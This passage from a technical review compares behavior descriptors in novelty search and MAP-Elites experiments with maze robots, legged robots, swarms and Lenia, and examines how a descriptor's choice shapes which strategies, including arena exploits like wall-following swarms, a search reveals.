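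Kistemaker and Whiteson, by contrast, found that irrelevant measurements and large blocks could slow novelty search badly. Part of the difference may be that their irrelevant points could move independently of the one that mattered, whereas a maze robot's successive positions depend on one another and on the walls. Lehman and Stanley also point to their evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so it tends to try simple behaviors before the convoluted ones that a long descriptor could reward.

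A coarse grid merges only robots that stop near each other. Lehman and Stanley also tried using fitness as the descriptor, which merges robots that are equally far from the goal, even if one is stuck in a dead end and the other is on the right route. With this descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when it used final position. Selecting for high fitness solved it in 3. An exact distance to the goal was less useful than a rough location. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging does harm when it hides the stepping stones to a solution, and that it can help when it removes differences unrelated to the task.

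How well a descriptor works also depends on the environment. With two of the maze's walls removed, so that robots could drift outward, novelty search with final position succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by fitness succeeded in 2.

### When the wrong descriptor did worse than none

The strongest evidence that the choice matters comes from *Quality Diversity*, in which Pugh, Soros and Stanley compared two descriptors, a robot's final position and its sequence of compass directions. They call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviors tends to lead to better ones. Final position is aligned because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal, but the sequence of directions is not, since a new sequence needn't bring the robot any closer.

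The researchers tested 15 versions of search in three mazes, running each version 20 times in each maze. One was the small maze in which some MAP-Elites runs had filled their cells with robots stuck in a dead end. The other two, called gauntlets, were much harder. Each had four routes to the goal through linked mazes about as hard as Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, and the time limit was too short for a robot to recover from a wrong turn.

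All 15 versions found solutions in the small maze. In both gauntlets, every version that used direction alone made significantly less progress toward the goal than plain selection by fitness. In the harder gauntlet, only one of these versions found any solutions, two in 20 runs. Every version that used final position, alone or with direction, did significantly better than selection by fitness. The researchers didn't correct their statistical tests for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences between versions are less certain than this overall pattern.

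The researchers always calculated the QD-score from the direction cells, whichever descriptor had guided the search. Surprisingly, searches guided by direction did not always score best. They did in the small maze, among searches with a single descriptor, but in the easier gauntlet direction and final position did about equally well. In the harder gauntlet, searches guided by final position scored significantly higher, because they reached parts of the maze that the direction-based searches never did and so found better robots for the direction cells.

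#### Using several descriptors at once

A designer who wants variety in direction could therefore search by final position and sort the results by direction afterward, but this leaves variety in direction to chance. Pugh and colleagues instead used both descriptors in the same run. Their version of MAP-Elites keeps a separate grid for each descriptor, as in the language-model experiment with 16 grids, and picks equal numbers of parents from the two grids.

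Separate grids have far fewer cells in total than one grid with all the dimensions. If final position had 1,024 cells, as direction did, the two grids would have 2,048 cells. A combined grid would have 1,024 × 1,024, or just over a million.

The most reliable method was a form of novelty search that rewarded new final positions, new combinations of directions, and better performance than robots with similar directions. It was among the best in all three mazes by QD-score. In the harder gauntlet, however, the best searches based on final position alone made more progress toward the goal than any that also used direction.

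Using several descriptors, each with its own grid, could also make exploits easier to find, although the maze experiments didn't test this. A strategy survives if it wins a cell in any one grid, and a gait with ordinary foot contact might occupy an unusual cell in a grid for energy use. But extra grids give a person more cells to check, and they don't help if every descriptor leaves out the same detail.

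Pugh and colleagues suggest checking whether a descriptor is aligned by running novelty search with it alone. If the search does no better than selection by fitness, the descriptor probably can't lead it past dead ends. This tests progress on the task, so a descriptor could pass and still fail to distinguish each exploit from some ordinary solution.

### Random measurements and random numbers

Six measurements drawn at random worked well for the six-legged robot, but a later experiment shows that the content of a descriptor matters. Faldor, Lange and Cully (2025), in *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, trained a neural network to decide which candidates should survive. The network receives every candidate's fitness and descriptor and scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring ones remain. The researchers trained one version to maximize fitness and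 tested it on simulated robots not used in training.

They then replaced the robots' descriptors with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, unrelated to the candidates. The algorithm now did about as well as a plain genetic algorithm, which selects by fitness and uses no descriptor. The original descriptors had given better results than either, so the algorithm's advantage came from the information in them.

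The size of that advantage is less certain. Faldor and colleagues also report that the difference between their algorithm and the plain genetic algorithm was not statistically significant across all the robot tasks combined. On one task with a four-legged robot, the two performed equally well. The experiment shows that a meaningless descriptor removes whatever benefit a meaningful one provided, but that benefit may be modest when fitness is already a good guide.

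"Random" means different things in these two experiments. Cully and colleagues chose the measurements at random, but each one recorded something real about how the robot walked. Of the 63 they drew from, 48 described individual legs, so a typical draw included four or five of those. Similar gaits usually had similar values, and an archive could separate a robot that relied on its front legs from one that didn't. Noise has neither property, since two copies of the same gait could receive completely different values.

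During training, Faldor and colleagues calculated descriptors by multiplying each candidate's genome by a table of random numbers. The table stayed the same throughout a task, so similar genomes received similar descriptors. These descriptors contain information about the genome, but similar genomes don't always behave alike.

### Why the results don't conflict

A search can tolerate a crude descriptor if something else guides it toward good solutions. Fitness provided much of that guidance for the six-legged robot. Fitness didn't guide the search in Lehman and Stanley's maze, but even a coarse version of final position showed roughly where a robot had ended up. When direction was the descriptor in the gauntlets, fitness drew the robots into dead ends and new directions didn't lead them out. The same descriptor worked well in the small maze, which supports this explanation.

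In the charging-station experiment in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, novelty search consistently found good solutions with a simple descriptor made up of the number of surviving robots and their average energy. It did significantly worse with a four-number descriptor that added the robots' speed and distance from the station.

The researchers then tried two ways of adding fitness to selection. One gave credit for novelty only to candidates above a gradually rising fitness threshold, and the other used a score that was 75% novelty and 25% fitness. Both methods significantly improved the results with the longer descriptor and made little difference with the shorter one. In the search for faults in a two-legged walker, MAP-Elites had likewise been less sensitive to the descriptor than novelty search.

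Extra measurements did not lower fitness in the swarm study's other task, in which seven robots had to gather in one place. The researchers described each run by the robots' average distance from the center of the group, the number of separate clusters, or both. The combined descriptor had 100 numbers, twice as many as either of the others, and led to slightly higher fitness. Its two halves were closely related, since robots in many clusters are also far from the center, so the search could not concentrate on varying only one of them.

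### Equal scores can hide different strategies

Bendib and colleagues list three standard measures for quality-diversity methods: coverage, QD-score and the highest fitness found. The experiments above mostly used these or similar ones, such as walking speed or the number of solved mazes. These measures don't record which strategies a search found, or whether a person could notice an odd one in the archive. Two descriptors can therefore score equally well on every standard measure but differ in what they reveal.

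High coverage does not guarantee diverse behavior. Suppose, as an extreme case, that MAP-Elites assigned each candidate to one of 1,000 cells at random. After 100,000 trials, the cells would have received an average of 100 candidates each, and almost certainly all of them would be filled. Each cell would keep the best candidate it had received, so the QD-score could also be high, even though all 1,000 solutions might use the same gait.

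Cully and colleagues' orientation descriptor records how often the body's tilt to each side exceeds 0.9 degrees, but not by how much. A robot rolled 170 degrees, almost onto its back, would have the same values for sideways tilt as an upright robot that leaned 2 degrees to the same side throughout. If the other angles matched, the robots would share a cell and the archive would keep only the faster one. Their foot-contact descriptor would separate the robots if the overturned one kept its feet off the ground, as the elbow-walking robot did. Even so, the two descriptors led to nearly identical speeds after 150 trials, 0.274 and 0.277 meters per second.

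The published results don't include the number of archive kinds, out of twelve, that contained an overturned robot. Counting them would be a simple way to test whether the descriptors reveal the same unintended strategies.

#### Robots that needed walls

The swarm researchers came closer to such a test by watching the best solutions from each search. In the gathering task, the search that used distance from the center and the one that used the number of clusters did not differ significantly in highest fitness, but they produced different strategies. The table describes typical or distinctive examples.

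| What guided the search | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Drove in large circles and stopped on meeting others, but left a cluster after a while if it stayed small |
| Novelty in distance from the center | Drove to a wall, then followed it or waited there until they met other robots |
| Novelty in the number of clusters | Followed one another in circles until they formed a single moving line |

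The difference comes from the descriptors. When robots head for different walls, their average distance from the center changes greatly, but the number of clusters hardly changes because the robots were already separate. When one robot follows another, the number of clusters falls, even if the average distance stays about the same.

Selection by fitness tended to steer swarms away from the walls, because spreading out lowered the score before it could help. The researchers sorted the runs by how the robots' distance from the center changed over time. Two of the groups contained successful swarms that had first spread out beyond their starting distance. Those groups made up 5.4% of the candidates when the search used distance from the center as the descriptor, and 0.3% when it selected by fitness. The researchers found no earlier report of evolved robots using walls to gather, though cockroaches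 do something similar.

This strategy solves the task inside a walled arena, but in an open field, robots that drive straight until they reach a wall might never meet. A designer who wanted a swarm for open ground would therefore consider it an exploit of the test arena, and would have been more likely to discover it with distance from the center as the descriptor. Comparing fitness scores would not have revealed this.

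In the charging task, the two-number descriptor led to much higher fitness than the four-number one, but it made a useful strategy less common. In some successful swarms, a robot charged its battery, moved a short distance away and stayed almost still until it needed to charge again. This saved energy, because a stationary robot used half as much as one at full speed. The researchers considered this one of the most interesting solutions. They attribute the difference in how often it appeared to aliasing, since the two-number descriptor doesn't record speed.

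These comparisons rely on people watching selected solutions. The paper doesn't give a count of each strategy, and the descriptors didn't separate the strategies completely. For example, many of the best swarms from the cluster-based search resembled those from fitness-based selection. The evidence shows that equal fitness doesn't guarantee the same strategies, but not how often a change of descriptor would hide a strategy.

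In a follow-up study, *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) replaced handwritten descriptors with general ones based on the robots' sensors and motors. With ten runs of each method, the best general descriptor for each task was not significantly worse than the handwritten one. Selection also gave fitness a weight of 30%, which may have reduced the differences. They compared the highest fitness each search found, so their results don't show whether the new descriptors led to wall-following, moving lines or something else.

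#### Measuring one search by another's descriptor

Researchers can compare searches by measuring each one's results with the descriptors used in the others, so they don't have to name every strategy. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer did this in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020), using Lenia, a computer simulation in which simple local rules produce patterns that can resemble living things. They used five descriptors of eight numbers each, three defined in advance and two learned from a collection of patterns. Each search ran 5,000 simulations to produce as much variety as possible by its own descriptor. They repeated each search ten times.

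Each search found patterns that varied widely when measured by its own descriptor, but much less when measured by the other four. This is strong evidence that a descriptor can change what a search discovers. However, these experiments in Lenia had no task or fitness function, so only the descriptor guided the search. The descriptors also recorded only the final picture, and none of the patterns was an exploit. The choice of descriptor may therefore matter less for a robot with a useful fitness function.

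Etcheverry and colleagues argue that no single descriptor can capture all interesting variety, because what counts as interesting depends on the observer. Their method starts with one learned descriptor and splits it in two whenever it stops improving. Each new descriptor specializes in its own group of patterns. A person can look at a few examples from each group and direct the search toward the promising groups, though the experiments used a simulated user.

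#### Counting behaviors that people recognize

Another approach is to count the kinds of behavior that a person can tell apart. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) describes an earlier project on swarms of very simple robots. Novelty search with five handwritten measurements led researchers to six kinds of group behavior. One of them, called milling, was previously unknown in robots that do no computation.

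*Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) reports a similar count for swarms that mix different kinds of robot. It compares handwritten measurements with a learned descriptor taken from an image-recognition network that had no training on swarms. The researchers grouped the results and looked at a representative of each group. On average, novelty search found barely more kinds of behavior than random sampling. Uninteresting behaviors were about 5% more common among its representatives than among those from random sampling when it used the handwritten descriptor, and about 40% more common when it used the learned one. The researchers concluded that novelty search had spent much of its time on swarms that had new descriptor values but did not look new to a person.
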